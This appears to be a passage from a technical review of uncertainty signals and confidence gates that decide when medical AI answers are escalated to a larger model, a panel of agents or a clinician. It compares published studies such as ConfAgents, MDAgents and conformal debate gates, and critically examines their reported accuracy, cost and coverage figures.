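Newer models are better calibrated. In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) asked six commercial models 100 questions in each of 20 specialties. Expected calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, was 0.060 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.063 for GPT-5, compared with 0.127 for the older GPT-4o. Averaged over the models, the error ranged from 0.041 for skin conditions to 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, so the same stated confidence can correspond to different accuracy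 in different specialties.

However, a signal with low calibration error can still be unsuitable for a gate. A model that is right 90% of the time and always states 90% confidence has no calibration error, but its AUROC is 0.5. Boie and colleagues did not measure AUROC, so we can't tell from their results whether GPT-5's stated confidence could pick out its errors.

*Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) tested models on questions about medical images and found no prompting strategy that consistently improved calibration. Asking for step-by-step reasoning helped little or not at all. Repeated sampling gave better calibration than the models' stated confidence but required more computation.

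### Agreement across repeated runs

Language models usually choose tokens partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. If nine of ten runs give appendicitis, the agreement is 0.9. Measuring agreement requires no access to the model's internals, so it can also be used when token probabilities are unavailable. *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations* counted GPT-4o's choices over ten runs because it could not obtain the model's token probabilities.

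To calculate semantic entropy for free-text answers, a program groups the answers by meaning and applies the entropy formula to the share of runs in each group. Suppose three of ten runs give "heart attack", three "myocardial infarction", three "pulmonary embolism" and one "pericarditis". The first two are names for the same condition, so there are three groups with shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the semantic entropy is 1.30 bits. A program that missed the synonym would calculate 1.90 bits and might escalate the case for no medical reason.

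Grouping can also take a lot of computation. In *Hallucination filtering in radiology vision-language models using discrete semantic entropy*, researchers had a model generate 15 answers to each question about an image, then judge whether the two answers in each of the 105 possible pairs implied each other. Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) write in *Semantic Reformulation Entropy for Robust Hallucination Detection in QA Tasks* that sampling noise and unstable grouping limit methods of this kind, and they propose paraphrasing the question as well as repeating it.

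The more serious weakness is that a model can give the same wrong answer every time. Ren and colleagues describe a patient who reports only a fever. Flu, a cold and pneumonia are all possible, but a model that has seen mostly flu may answer "flu" in every run, and full agreement then reflects how common flu is in its training data. In Mudgal's tests, Gemma3-1B gave consistent wrong answers, so the gate never escalated them. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* found the same problem in much larger models, including o1 and DeepSeek-R1, whose agreement overstated their accuracy on clinical problems that they often got wrong.

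### Why the medical benchmarks disagree

*Mind the Gap* compared stated confidence, token probability and semantic entropy in ten open models on 1,810 medical questions. Semantic entropy, calculated from ten runs, was generally the best for both ranking and calibration, while token probability did poorly. Bentegeac and colleagues, by contrast, obtained high AUROCs from token probability. The results probably differ because Bentegeac and colleagues used the probability of the answer letter alone, whereas *Mind the Gap* averaged over all the tokens in a full written answer, most of which have little to do with the choice of diagnosis.

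The same benchmark also tested a signal that needs less computation, for models that write out their reasoning. It counted the tokens, self-directed questions and occurrences of "Wait" in the reasoning, and combined the counts in a regression. With two reasoning models, this signal performed nearly as well as semantic entropy while needing only a single run. Fitting the regression requires labelled cases, and the benchmark used 40% of its questions for this.

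Conformal set size was less useful for ranking cases by uncertainty. Llama-3.1-70B's sets averaged barely more than one option, so an operator could not have used set size to select the most doubtful fifth of cases for escalation.

In *Knowing When to Abstain*, Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) found that set size grew as accuracy fell across their tests on two collections of medical exam questions. Removing details needed for the right answer from each question enlarged the sets less than adding an option to abstain did. Part of that difference may arise simply because the added option is another label that can enter the set. Even so, the weak response to missing information is a concern, because clinicians often work with incomplete histories.

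Ren and colleagues tested this situation more directly. They turned three datasets into open-ended diagnosis tasks and revealed each case in six steps, from 1% to 100% of the information. None of the 27 signals they tested was reliable everywhere. With Llama-3.1, token entropy had an AUROC of 0.766 on exam cases from MedQA but 0.501 on DDXPlus, a set of synthetic consultations. Stated confidence did poorly on MedQA but well on DDXPlus and on real doctor-patient dialogues, where it beat both token probabilities and agreement. A hospital that chose its signal based on results from exam cases could therefore choose the wrong one for consultations.

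The study also reports correlations of 0.98 or more between GPT-4.1's stated confidence and its accuracy. Each correlation is calculated from six points, one per information level. The correlations show that average confidence rises as the model is given more information about the patients, but they don't show whether confidence can rank individual patients, which a gate has to do.

The researchers' own method, MedConf, bases the model's stated confidence on evidence. It retrieves medical texts about the proposed diagnosis, lists the expected symptoms and marks each as supported, missing or contradicted by what the patient said. The model then gives a confidence score from 0 to 100. On DDXPlus with Llama-3.1, MedConf's AUROC was 0.129 higher than the average of the 27 other signals, which is an easier comparison than the best of them would be. Each score also requires a text search and several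 model calls.

### Five runs on 551 hospital cases

*On-premise medical AI agents for reliable clinical decision-making* (Zhang, Wölflein and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed test on patient records. The researchers used 551 cases from a Boston hospital, covering seven conditions, including appendicitis, pneumonia and pulmonary embolism. A language model, GLM-4.5-Air, acted as the doctor. It questioned a second model acting as the patient, requested examination and test results from the record, and gave a diagnosis with its reasoning. The researchers ran each case five times from the beginning.

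They measured agreement without sorting the answers into groups. A small language model converted each diagnosis into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and consistency was the average similarity over all pairs of runs:

consistency = 2 / (N(N − 1)) × Σ cos(eᵢ, eⱼ)

N is the number of runs, eᵢ is the vector for run i, and the sum covers each pair once. Five runs make ten pairs. If four runs give the same diagnosis and one differs, six pairs have a similarity of 1 and four have a lower similarity s, so consistency is 0.6 + 0.4s. Consistency reaches 0.90 only if s is at least 0.75. A threshold of 0.90 therefore requires five matching diagnoses, or one outlier worded very similarly to the other four.

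Consistency of the diagnosis predicted whether it was correct with an AUROC of 0.860. Internal probability, the geometric mean of the token probabilities in the diagnosis, scored significantly lower at 0.747 (P = 0.0011). A count of hedging words such as "possible" and "may" in the reasoning scored 0.792. The density of medical terms in the reasoning scored 0.426, slightly worse than guessing. Consistency was also the best signal of a correct diagnosis in three other models.

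With a threshold of 0.90, the gate would have sorted the cases like this:

| Diagnosis | Escalated | Retained | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 49 | 3 | 52 |
| Right | 230 | 269 | 499 |
| Total | 279 | 272 | 551 |

The gate retained 49.4% of the cases (95% confidence interval 45.2% to 53.5%), and 98.9% of the retained diagnoses were correct (96.8% to 99.6%), so the error rate among retained cases could plausibly be from 0.4% to 3.2%. Sensitivity to errors was 94%, but specificity was only 54%, so almost half of the correct diagnoses went to a clinician unnecessarily. Internal probability did worse, retaining only 22.5% of the cases at its strictest threshold, 0.98, with 97.6% correct. Both methods missed about three errors, but internal probability retained fewer than half as many cases.

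Some apparent errors came from the labels. In one case, the agent repeatedly diagnosed epiploic appendagitis, an inflammation of fatty tissue on the bowel, as the radiology report had. The coding system had no code for that condition, so the record listed diverticulitis.

In a stress test, the researchers withheld the medical history from the model that acted as the patient, which then made up symptoms. Diagnostic accuracy fell from 90.6% to 70.2%. Consistency still distinguished errors from correct diagnoses well, with an AUROC of 0.875. Its values also dropped sharply, so a fixed threshold would have escalated more cases. Internal probability fell much less overall, and for pneumonia it rose and stayed above 0.90 while accuracy declined. A gate on internal probability would have continued to retain many of these cases when escalation was most needed.

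Results were weaker on VivaBench, a set of 990 difficult cases drawn from published reports. With another model, Qwen-3.5, consistency had an AUROC of 0.719. Accuracy on the retained cases peaked at 89.9%, at a threshold that retained 32.0% of all cases. Physicians who reviewed ten of the errors found that in some, the agent had settled on a familiar but wrong diagnosis, such as multiple myeloma for a patient whose high calcium came from an overactive parathyroid gland. In others, the agent had named the urgent problem at presentation, but the benchmark expected a cause that doctors established only later.

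Five runs used about five times as many tokens as one. The researchers also tried three runs and ten, with the same threshold of 0.90:

| Runs per case | Retained | Retained diagnoses correct | Retained errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 51.7% | 97.5% | 7 |
| 5 | 49.4% | 98.9% | 3 |
| 10 | 46.3% | 99.6% | 1 |

Increasing the number of runs per case from three to ten removed six errors among 551 patients. Whether that justifies the extra computing depends on how harmful the errors are.

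This method would also be hard to use in a clinic. Each run was a complete consultation with new questions to the simulated patient, and a clinic cannot interview a real patient five times. It could run the model repeatedly on one transcript, but the same questions would be missing from every run. The model's answers would probably agree more often, and their agreement would be weaker evidence that they were right.

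### Ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout

For image classifiers, designers can use an ensemble of several separately trained networks and treat disagreement among them as the uncertainty signal. Training an ensemble takes a lot of computation, and the operator must run every network on every case.

Monte Carlo dropout needs only one network. Dropout switches off a random part of the network at each training step. If the operator leaves it on during use and runs the same image repeatedly, the predictions vary, and their standard deviation measures the uncertainty. *Bayesian uncertainty estimation improves clinical decision making in medical AI agents* (Hauke, Wienholt and colleagues, 2026) did this 30 times per image with a network that looks for eight findings on chest x-rays. The distance of the ordinary prediction from 0.5 detected errors with an AUROC of 0.74. Adding the dropout signal raised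 this to 0.77, an improvement of 0.023 before rounding (95% confidence interval 0.014 to 0.033). The gain is real but small, and the 30 additional runs are practical here because the network has only about 21 million parameters.

The researchers then tested whether a language-model agent could use the signal. They gave 500 x-ray cases to an agent built on GPT-5.1, which decided for each finding whether to accept the network's result or escalate by ordering a check, such as a second reading by a radiologist. Across four conditions, the agent received the prediction either alone or with dropout uncertainty, and it saw that information either as raw numbers or as a flag marking each finding "elevated risk" or "normal".

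The agent escalated 63% of the network's errors when it was given the prediction and dropout uncertainty as raw numbers, and 79% with the flag. The flag also raised the share by 11 percentage points when it used the prediction alone. Among findings with above-median uncertainty, the agent's escalation rate rose from 66% to 84%, and confident misdiagnoses, in which the agent committed to a wrong result, fell from 8.5% to 2.7%.

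Some of that fall came from the agent committing less often. If the percentages are shares of all the high-uncertainty findings, the error rate among those the agent committed to fell from about 25% (8.5 out of 34) to 17% (2.7 out of 16). On that reading, the flag also helped the agent choose which findings to commit to, but about one in six of these decisions was still wrong.

To produce the flag, Hauke and colleagues fitted a model to labelled cases and chose a threshold, so the flag also reflected how uncertainty had related to past errors. The agent with raw numbers got only a few reference values for the dropout uncertainty. The researchers are therefore only partly right to conclude that the agent had the same information in both formats and could not interpret the numbers. Designers should still calibrate the gate on past cases and pass on the decision, rather than leave a language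 model to judge whether a standard deviation of, say, 0.08 is high. The experiment ended at the agent's choice, so it does not show what the checks would have found.

### What makes a signal usable

A gate needs a signal that ranks errors well on the kinds of cases the hospital sees. Token entropy worked on exam cases but failed on synthetic consultations, so a result from one setting may be a poor guide to another. A local test also needs enough errors to estimate the gate's sensitivity precisely. Zhang and colleagues had 52 errors, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 84% to 98%.

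Cost matters more for the gate than for the second stage because the operator pays for the signal on every case. Suppose the signal takes k runs of the first-pass model and the second stage costs as much as C runs. With an escalation rate e, the average cost is k + eC, which is less than sending every case to the second stage only if

e < 1 − k/C

If each case takes five runs and a panel costs as much as ten, the gate saves money only if it escalates fewer than 50% of cases. The gate in the hospital test escalated 50.6%, so it would have saved nothing with such a panel. It makes more sense when cases are escalated to a clinician, whose time costs far more than four additional runs.

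| Signal | Work per case | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability, margin, entropy | One run | Token probabilities |
| Yes/no self-check | One run and one more token | Token probabilities |
| Stated confidence | One run, sometimes with a follow-up question | None |
| Agreement or semantic entropy | About 3 to 15 runs, plus any grouping | None |
| Monte Carlo dropout | About 30 runs | The network itself |
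| Ensemble | One run of each network | Several trained networks |

The signal must also stay stable when the software changes. In *Evaluating large language models for diagnostic reasoning from unstructured clinical narratives*, a study of epilepsy, adding worked examples to the prompt raised an entropy-based confidence score by 13.75%, and adding a specialist's reasoning raised it by 21%. After such a change, an old threshold would retain more cases whether or not accuracy had improved to match. Consistency has a similar weakness. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the small model that compares diagnoses, the share of cases retained at a threshold of 0.85 rose from 62.6% to 73.9%, but accuracy on the retained cases did not improve. An operator therefore has to recalculate the threshold after changing the prompt, the model or the comparison method.

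Limited access to a model's outputs can restrict which signals a hospital can use. Machcha and colleagues had to leave OpenAI's reasoning models out of part of their study because the company does not release token probabilities for them. A hospital using such a model can use its stated confidence, which is cheap but often uninformative, or pay for repeated runs.

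## Escalating to longer reasoning or a panel of models

Zhao and colleagues built ConfAgents, which combines stated confidence, one of the signals that need the least compute, with a compute-intensive second stage. One language model plays every role. It first answers alone, and if its prediction set holds more than one option, copies of the model acting as specialists search a medical manual for evidence before it answers again.

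### How ConfAgents handles a case

In the first pass, the model answers a multiple-choice question and gives a confidence for each option, with the confidences adding up to 1. Zhao and colleagues consider a model's own confidence too unreliable to use directly, so they apply conformal prediction to it. But calibration does not improve how well the confidences rank errors.

The gate follows the split conformal procedure with α = 0.05, but instead of using a fixed calibration set, it retrieves the labelled questions closest in meaning to each new question and calculates a new cut-off from them. It has no rule for an empty set, which is the gap described earlier.

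Suppose the set for the patient with chest pain contains a blood clot in the lung and pneumonia. The main model lists the medical fields that these diagnoses belong to and creates one assistant per field, perhaps a lung specialist and a blood specialist. If it assigned both diagnoses to lung medicine alone, there would be only one assistant. Each assistant then works through a loop:

1. It writes three search questions, for example about which findings separate a clot from pneumonia.
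2. For each question, it retrieves the three most relevant passages from the Merck Manual, a standard medical reference.
3. It writes a report that weighs the options against the passages.
4. It gives a judgement. If this is still ambiguous, it revises its questions and starts again, for up to three rounds.

An assistant that uses all three rounds runs nine searches and reads up to 27 passages. The main model then receives its own first answer and all the reports, and chooses the final answer. The assistants do not debate one another, which the researchers list as a limitation.

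### Results on exam questions

Zhao and colleagues tested ConfAgents on four collections of multiple-choice questions: MedQA, the medical parts of the general-knowledge test MMLU, MedBullets (a question bank for US licensing exams) and AfriMedQA (South African board exams). They made a hard and a normal subset of 100 questions from each. They compared it with four panel systems, usually with three agents and three rounds of discussion. Two, MedAgents and ColaCare, appeared in the first section. In ReConcile, several agents discuss a question and then vote, with confident votes given more weight. The fourth, from *MDAgents* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2024), chooses the size of the panel to suit the question.

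With GPT-4o in every role, the accuracies and average times per question were:

| Method | MedQA | MMLU | MedBullets | AfriMedQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single call | 56.8%, 1.2 s | 68.0%, 1.2 s | 45.8%, 1.2 s | 47.5%, 1.2 s |
| Single call with two worked examples | 72.4%, 1.2 s | 78.3%, 1.1 s | 68.5%, 1.1 s | 60.9%, 1.1 s |
| MedAgents | 78.8%, 70.2 s | 78.8%, 71.6 s | 72.1%, 73.6 s | 57.4%, 60.9 s |
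| ColaCare | 79.9%, 56.7 s | 79.1%, 50.7 s | 72.0%, 54.9 s | 60.0%, 56.5 s |
| ReConcile | 78.1%, 46.1 s | 79.8%, 40.7 s | 70.3%, 45.6 s | 58.9%, 43.0 s |
| MDAgents | 75.1%, 25.2 s | 80.4%, 12.0 s | 66.7%, 32.5 s | 61.9%, 11.0 s |
| ConfAgents | 80.2%, 9.1 s | 80.7%, 6.7 s | 70.8%, 30.1 s | 64.6%, 15.3 s |

On MedQA, ConfAgents scored 80.21% in 9.1 seconds, while the other panels took 25 to 70 seconds. It led the best of them by only 0.3 points on both MedQA and MMLU, and two panels beat it on MedBullets, so it achieved similar accuracy in less time. Results were more mixed with DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model. ConfAgents beat the best other panel by 4.3 points on MedQA and 8.4 on AfriMedQA, but on MMLU it scored 80.0% against 84.4% for MedAgents.

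A weak first pass can slow the system down. On MedQA, ConfAgents took 19.0 seconds and scored 55% with GPT-4o-mini, compared with 9.1 seconds and 77% with the larger GPT-4o. The smaller model probably left more options in its prediction sets and so escalated more questions. A hospital that chose a very small model to save money could lose the savings in the second stage.

When the researchers raised α, accuracy declined gradually on the four question sets and processing time dropped sharply. They chose 0.05 as a compromise between accuracy and speed. Under their rule, a higher α can only reduce escalations, because an empty set never triggers the panel.

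### How many questions it escalated

Zhao and colleagues ran an ablation with DeepSeek-V3 on MedQA, removing one part of the system at a time. The table also includes the single-call result from their main results.

| Version | Accuracy | Time per question | Total tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single call | 65.7% | 6.7 s | – |
| Without repeated retrieval | 65.5% | 10.8 s | 74,552 |
| Plain confidence threshold as the gate | 67.8% | 109.9 s | 861,917 |
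| Full ConfAgents | 75.7% | 65.7 s | 556,503 |
| Every question escalated | 76.5% | 193.3 s | 1,561,235 |

These figures allow a rough estimate of the escalation rate, e. If the first pass takes 6.7 seconds, the second stage takes about 193.3 − 6.7 = 186.6 seconds, so

65.7 = 6.7 + 186.6e

which gives e = 0.32. The full system also used 36% of the tokens of the version that escalated everything. By either measure, it escalated about a third of the questions. This is an inference from averages and not a rate that the researchers measured. It assumes that an escalated question takes as long as the average question does when every question goes to the panel. If uncertain questions need more rounds of retrieval, the true rate was lower.

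The comparison between the last two rows is the best evidence for the gate. The gate cut the time by two-thirds and lowered accuracy by 0.8 percentage points. However, each accuracy has a standard deviation of about 3 points, so the real loss could be several points. The table gives accuracy only for all questions together, so the error rate among retained questions is unknown.

### Where the improvement came from

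Much of ConfAgents' advantage over a single GPT-4o call disappears when the single call has a better prompt. Adding two worked examples to the prompt raised accuracy on MedQA from 56.8% to 72.4% with no increase in time. Across the four question sets, the examples alone gave between two-thirds and nine-tenths of ConfAgents' improvement. On every set except MedQA, the remaining gap was under 4 points, which is within the uncertainty of such a small test. With DeepSeek-V3, the examples lowered accuracy on MedQA by 2.1 points, so the case for ConfAgents is stronger with that model. A hospital should still improve its first-pass prompt before it pays for a panel.

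It is also unclear whether conformal prediction was better than a simple threshold. In the ablation, the version with a plain confidence threshold scored 7.9 points lower than the full system and took much longer, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to poor decisions about when to escalate. By the same calculation as above, that version escalated about 55% of the questions. A fair test would have adjusted the threshold until that version escalated about a third of them, as the full system did.

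The accuracy results are also odd. The plain threshold sent more questions to the same panel but gained only 2 points over the single call, while the conformal gate gained 10. If this effect is real, the threshold must have escalated mostly questions that the panel could not improve and left the ones it could improve to the single call. This is possible because the conformal cut-off varies from question to question. But with standard deviations of about 3 and 4 points, chance could explain much of the difference.

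The retrieval ablation has a similar problem. Limiting each assistant to one round of retrieval removed the whole gain over the single call, but this version used only 13% as many tokens as the full system. Because the full system does at most three rounds, a one-round version should need at least a third as many tokens. The limited version therefore either escalated far fewer questions or differed in more than the number of rounds.

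The paper's baseline results also differ between tables. In the timing comparison described in the first section, a single GPT-4o call got 48.6% of MedQA questions right and MedAgents got 58.8%. In the main results, they scored 56.8% and 78.8%. The benefit of that panel is 10 points in one table and 22 in the other. ConfAgents' own accuracy on MedQA with GPT-4o varies less, from 77.0% to 80.21%. Different subsets might explain the discrepancies, but the tables do not list the subset used for each result.

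### Calibrating on similar questions

ConfAgents calculates a new cut-off for each question, which weakens the conformal guarantee. The new question determines which calibration questions the system retrieves. If the new question swapped places with one of them, the system would retrieve a different group, so the exchangeability assumption fails.

Calibrating on similar questions may still produce better sets, for example if the model finds questions about heart rhythm harder than questions about skin. But the theory then doesn't guarantee 95% coverage, so coverage has to be checked on test data. With α = 0.05, calibrating on fewer than 19 retrieved questions would put every option in every set.

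Zhao and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness, that the gate may make poor decisions when the question bank has nothing resembling the current case. Doctors would most want a second opinion in those cases.

### What the human raters preferred

In a separate test, 14 raters compared answers from ConfAgents, MedAgents, ColaCare and MDAgents on 16 questions, half from MedQA and half from MedBullets. The raters were medical or doctoral students in fields that included clinical medicine and bioinformatics. They saw the four answers in random order without the systems' names. They preferred ConfAgents in 214 of 224 comparisons (95.54%). Nine raters chose it every time, and the rater who chose it least often did so for 11 of the 16 questions.

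Accuracy alone cannot explain such a large preference, since the four systems' scores with GPT-4o differed by only about 5 points on either question set. The raters may have liked how ConfAgents presented its answers, or its use of a medical manual. Either could matter to clinicians, but a persuasive explanation can also make a wrong answer harder to notice. With only 16 questions, the result is weak evidence about other kinds of case.

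### Judging complexity before answering

MDAgents sets the amount of work for each question before any agent tries to answer it, which makes it a router rather than a gate, as the first section defines those terms. A model acting as moderator rates each question as low, moderate or high in complexity. A single agent answers low-complexity questions. For moderate ones, a team of specialists discusses the case until its members agree or reach a limit on rounds, with feedback from the moderator when they disagree. For high-complexity questions, several teams work in sequence, and each writes a report for the teams after it. Low-, moderate- and high-complexity questions took an average of 14.7, 95.5 and 226 seconds, respectively.

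Kim and colleagues tested the system on 50 questions from each of ten datasets, mostly with GPT-4. It had the best accuracy on seven of them, including MedQA, where it scored 88.7%, compared with 83.9% for the best single-agent method and 81.3% for the best panel. They also compared letting the moderator choose the complexity level with fixing it for every question. On text-only questions, accuracy was 81.2% when the moderator chose, compared with 64.2% when every question went to the single agent, 71.6% at the moderate level and 65.8% at the high level.

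The most elaborate panel was barely better than a single agent when it handled every question. If this result holds on larger samples, routing helps MDAgents mainly because different questions suit different arrangements. Adding a critic agent also did not raise accuracy in the study of 551 hospital cases described earlier, so a designer cannot assume that a larger second stage is better.

The moderator rated 64% of the text-only questions as highly complex, which limited the time that routing saved. At 226 seconds each, these questions alone would bring the average across all questions to at least about 145 seconds. The system made fewer model calls per question than MedAgents (9.3 against 20.3), but it also used fewer agents (three against five). Sampling one agent five times took 6.0 calls.

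Kim and colleagues tested the moderator's judgement by running 25 MedQA questions ten times at each level. They estimated that the moderator picked the most accurate level with a probability of 0.81 (± 0.29). That is encouraging, but 25 exam questions are too few to show that the moderator would work on patients.

More basically, complexity differs from uncertainty. A patient with heart failure, diabetes and kidney disease may need a drug adjustment that any good model knows. Another patient may have a single unusual symptom that looks simple but leads the model to the wrong diagnosis. A moderator would tend to send the first patient to the panel and the second to a single agent. A gate that measures uncertainty in the model's answer is more likely to route both patients correctly, unless the model is confidently wrong about the second. The moderator's advantage is that it doesn't need probabilities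 or labelled calibration cases.

### Models that set their own reasoning effort

Many current language models can write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and some now determine when to do so. Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, part of the documentation for its Claude models, explains that the model determines whether to reason, and how much, for each request. A simple factual question may get an immediate answer, while a multistep problem gets longer reasoning. The operator can set an effort level from "low" to "max". The model almost always reasons at "high", the default, and skips reasoning on simple tasks at "low".

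This lets the model decide whether to answer directly or reason longer. The operator doesn't have to build a gate, but gives up control over that decision. An effort level is soft guidance, with no target error rate and no threshold that could be calibrated on past cases. The operator can still count how often the model reasons, because the response marks any reasoning as a separate block. Anthropic warns that less reasoning may reduce quality on some tasks, and recommends comparing quality, response time and token use on a representative sample of requests.

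A hospital could also keep an external gate, run every case with little or no reasoning, and escalate the uncertain ones to a higher effort level. The possible benefit depends on how many errors the extra reasoning corrects. *Jev in Medicine* (Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho, 2026) measured this for GPT-6 Sol, an OpenAI model used as a comparison for a faster system.

| Test | No reasoning | Medium reasoning |
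|---|---|---|
| MetaMedQA (1,373 exam questions) | 80.7% | 82.7% |
| PubMedQA (500 questions on research abstracts) | 76.6% | 78.2% |
| DiagnosisArena (915 difficult published cases) | 79.2% | 82.4% |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* (34 cases) | 76.5% | 82.4% |

Reasoning helped slightly on all four tests. The largest difference, on the journal cases, amounts to two patients. On MetaMedQA, reasoning corrected only 28 more answers than it made wrong.

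The model also stated a probability for each option. If a gate had accepted the MetaMedQA answers it gave without reasoning only when the chosen option had a probability of at least 0.9, about 183 questions would have been escalated. About 104 of those answers, more than half, were wrong, so the gate would have selected questions well. But the second stage could have corrected only a minority of the wrong answers.

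This example is somewhat pessimistic because MetaMedQA is an unusual test. The correct choice for 162 of its questions is "I don't know or cannot answer", and some of these questions are about an organ that does not exist. With medium reasoning, GPT-6 Sol chose that option for 8.6% of the 162, so they account for about 148 of its 237 errors. Reasoning added 3.2 points (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 4.9) on DiagnosisArena, which is closer to clinical work.

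On patient records, extra effort made even less difference. *CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave AI systems access to records from a Boston hospital and had them investigate questions such as whether staff had followed a protocol. They could answer yes, no, not enough data, or medically ambiguous. Claude Opus 4.8 was right on 71.6% of 148 cases at low effort and 72.3% at both medium and high effort, a difference of one case. High effort typically used 72% more output tokens per case than low effort.

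Chatrath and colleagues suggest that the difficulty lay in finding the right evidence and choosing between the four verdicts, not in the depth of reasoning. That seems plausible, because longer reasoning cannot give a model a test result it has not looked up. It may also explain why a second stage like that of ConfAgents, which searches a medical manual, could help where more reasoning alone does not. No one has compared such a search with longer reasoning on the same cases using a current model.

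Other kinds of task can benefit far more from longer reasoning. On one non-medical benchmark in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026), GPT-5.6-terra scored 7.3% without reasoning, 89.7% at low effort and 97.0% at the highest level tested. Because the size of the benefit and the best effort level differ between kinds of work, designers should measure each level on local cases.

Models of similar quality also vary widely in how much they reason. *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical benchmarks, found that the open model GLM-4.7 came close to GPT-5.2 at medium effort but used more than five times as many tokens. Switching from a first-pass model that reasons at length to one that uses fewer tokens might save as much as adding a gate.

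### Putting the gate after the debate

In ConfAgents, the gate determines whether a panel meets. In Conformal Social Choice, a method from Wang and colleagues, the panel debates every question first, and the gate then determines whether to accept its answer or send it to a person. This saves human attention but no computing. Each question takes 12 model calls, because three models (Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 32B) answer once and then revise their answers in three further rounds, each time after receiving a summary of the reasoning and probabilities from the round before.

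The debate raised majority-vote accuracy much more in some subjects than in others. On the engineering questions from MMLU-Pro, accuracy rose from 67.6% to 80.0%, but on the health questions only from 79.3% to 80.7%.

Debate also led the models to agree on wrong answers. Across eight subjects and 4,158 test questions, the three models initially disagreed on 1,963. By the last round, they had unanimously settled on a wrong answer to 469 of these, or 23.9%. In health, they did so on 46 of the 145 questions where they had initially disagreed. Including the questions where they agreed from the start, the panel gave 586 unanimous wrong answers and 3,434 unanimous right ones. A system that accepted every unanimous answer would have been wrong on 14.6% of them.

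Wang and colleagues averaged the three models' probabilities after the last round and built a conformal set for each question at α = 0.05. The set held more than one option for 480 of the 586 unanimous wrong answers (81.9%) and about 1,095 of the unanimous right ones (31.9%). So about 30% of the unanimous answers that the gate flagged were wrong, compared with about 4.3% of those it did not flag. Some of the unflagged answers had empty sets, which their policy would also send to a person.

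They then compared this gate with simpler ones. The simplest accepted an answer if its average probability was at least 0.95, a threshold that they fixed without any calibration data. The table shows the share of unanimous answers that each gate flagged after the last round:

| Subject | Wrong, conformal set | Wrong, 0.95 threshold | Right, conformal set | Right, 0.95 threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
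| Health | 88.1% | 82.1% | 69.3% | 53.4% |
| Law | 97.5% | 88.3% | 95.9% | 75.3% |
| Mathematics | 11.4% | 60.0% | 0.6% | 6.3% |
| All eight subjects | 81.9% | 79.4% | 31.9% | 26.8% |

Overall, the conformal gate caught about 15 more errors than the fixed threshold but made about 175 more unnecessary escalations. The researchers also tuned two other gates on the calibration questions, one with a threshold on the top probability and one with a threshold on entropy. These flagged 79.7% and 80.0% of the wrong answers, respectively, and slightly more of the right answers than the conformal gate did. Wang and colleagues conclude that simple rules catch errors about as well as conformal prediction. This test used far more questions than the ConfAgents ablation, so it is better evidence on whether conformal prediction improves a gate's choices. Conformal prediction still has the advantage of giving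 the reviewer a shortlist.

At a given α, the share of questions the gate flags depends on the panel's accuracy. In the mathematics row, the panel was right on about 94% of the questions, so the sets could hold a single answer almost every time and still miss the correct one only about 5% of the time. The gate therefore did not flag most of the errors. The panel was much less accurate in law, and the gate flagged nearly everything there at the same α.

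The health results are the most relevant here and are not especially favourable. The gate caught 59 of 67 unanimous errors but also flagged about 232 of 335 correct answers, so a clinician would have reviewed roughly four correct answers for each error caught. The researchers used ten-option exam questions and did not test patient records or the reviewer's decisions.

To reduce computation, Wang and colleagues also tried stopping each debate as soon as its set held a single answer. On health questions, this rule settled 34.2% by the last round, and 93.0% of the answers it accepted before that round were correct. Stopping when the models agreed settled 93.4%, but only 84.8% of the answers accepted before the last round were correct. The single-answer rule was more accurate because it accepted fewer answers, not because the models reasoned better.

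Stopping early also loses the coverage guarantee, which holds only for a round chosen in advance. A wrong singleton in any round ends the debate, so each round adds another chance to accept an error. With four rounds at α = 0.05, the per-round guarantees ensure only that the overall miss rate is at most 20%. The same problem arises in a cascade of models with a conformal gate after each one.

ConfAgents has no gate after its panel. Once the system escalates a question, it accepts the main model's final answer, even if the assistants' reports conflict or all support the same mistake. A second gate could catch some of these errors, but it would need its own calibration on escalated cases, because the panel's probabilities will differ from those of the first pass. It would also need somewhere to send cases the panel could not settle. Zhao and colleagues propose sending the most uncertain cases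 to a human clinician, but they have not tested this.

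## Escalating to a clinician

When the second stage is a person, its main cost is a specialist's time, which a hospital can't buy by the second as it does computing. The specialist's answer may also depend on what the system shows about the first pass. Clinicians also make mistakes: *Simulating workload reduction with an AI-based prostate cancer detection pathway* (Fransen, Bosma and colleagues, 2025) reports that radiologists at three hospitals caught 83% to 95% of significant prostate cancers on MRI scans and correctly cleared 54% to 78% of the men without one.

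These mistakes limit what a gate can achieve. With an escalation rate e,

overall error rate = (1 − e) × retained-case error + e × clinician's error rate on escalated cases

In the test on 551 hospital cases, the gate escalated 279, 49 of which the model had got wrong. Escalation would therefore have reduced errors only if clinicians got fewer than 49 (17.6%) of them wrong. Clinicians' usual error rate is a poor guide to how they would do on these cases, because a case that is ambiguous to the model may well be ambiguous to a doctor too.

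### A larger model first, then a person

Fanconi and van der Schaar put a larger model between the first-pass model and the clinician. Their system works like this:

1. The small model answers. Either the small or the large model then checks the answer, and the system compares the probabilities of "Yes, it is correct" and "No".
2. A curve fitted to 100 labelled questions converts that score into a probability that the answer is right, which they call confidence. The fit also gives a standard deviation around this probability, which they call uncertainty.
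3. If the uncertainty is above a threshold, the case goes to the human expert.
4. Otherwise, the system accepts the answer if confidence is high enough, and asks the larger model if it isn't.
5. The larger model's answer goes through the same uncertainty check, and the expert gets the case if it fails.

The starting thresholds were 0.5 for confidence and 0.05 for uncertainty, measured as a standard deviation. An answer with a confidence of 0.45 and a standard deviation of 0.03 would go to the larger model, while one with a confidence of 0.40 and a standard deviation of 0.08 would go to the expert.

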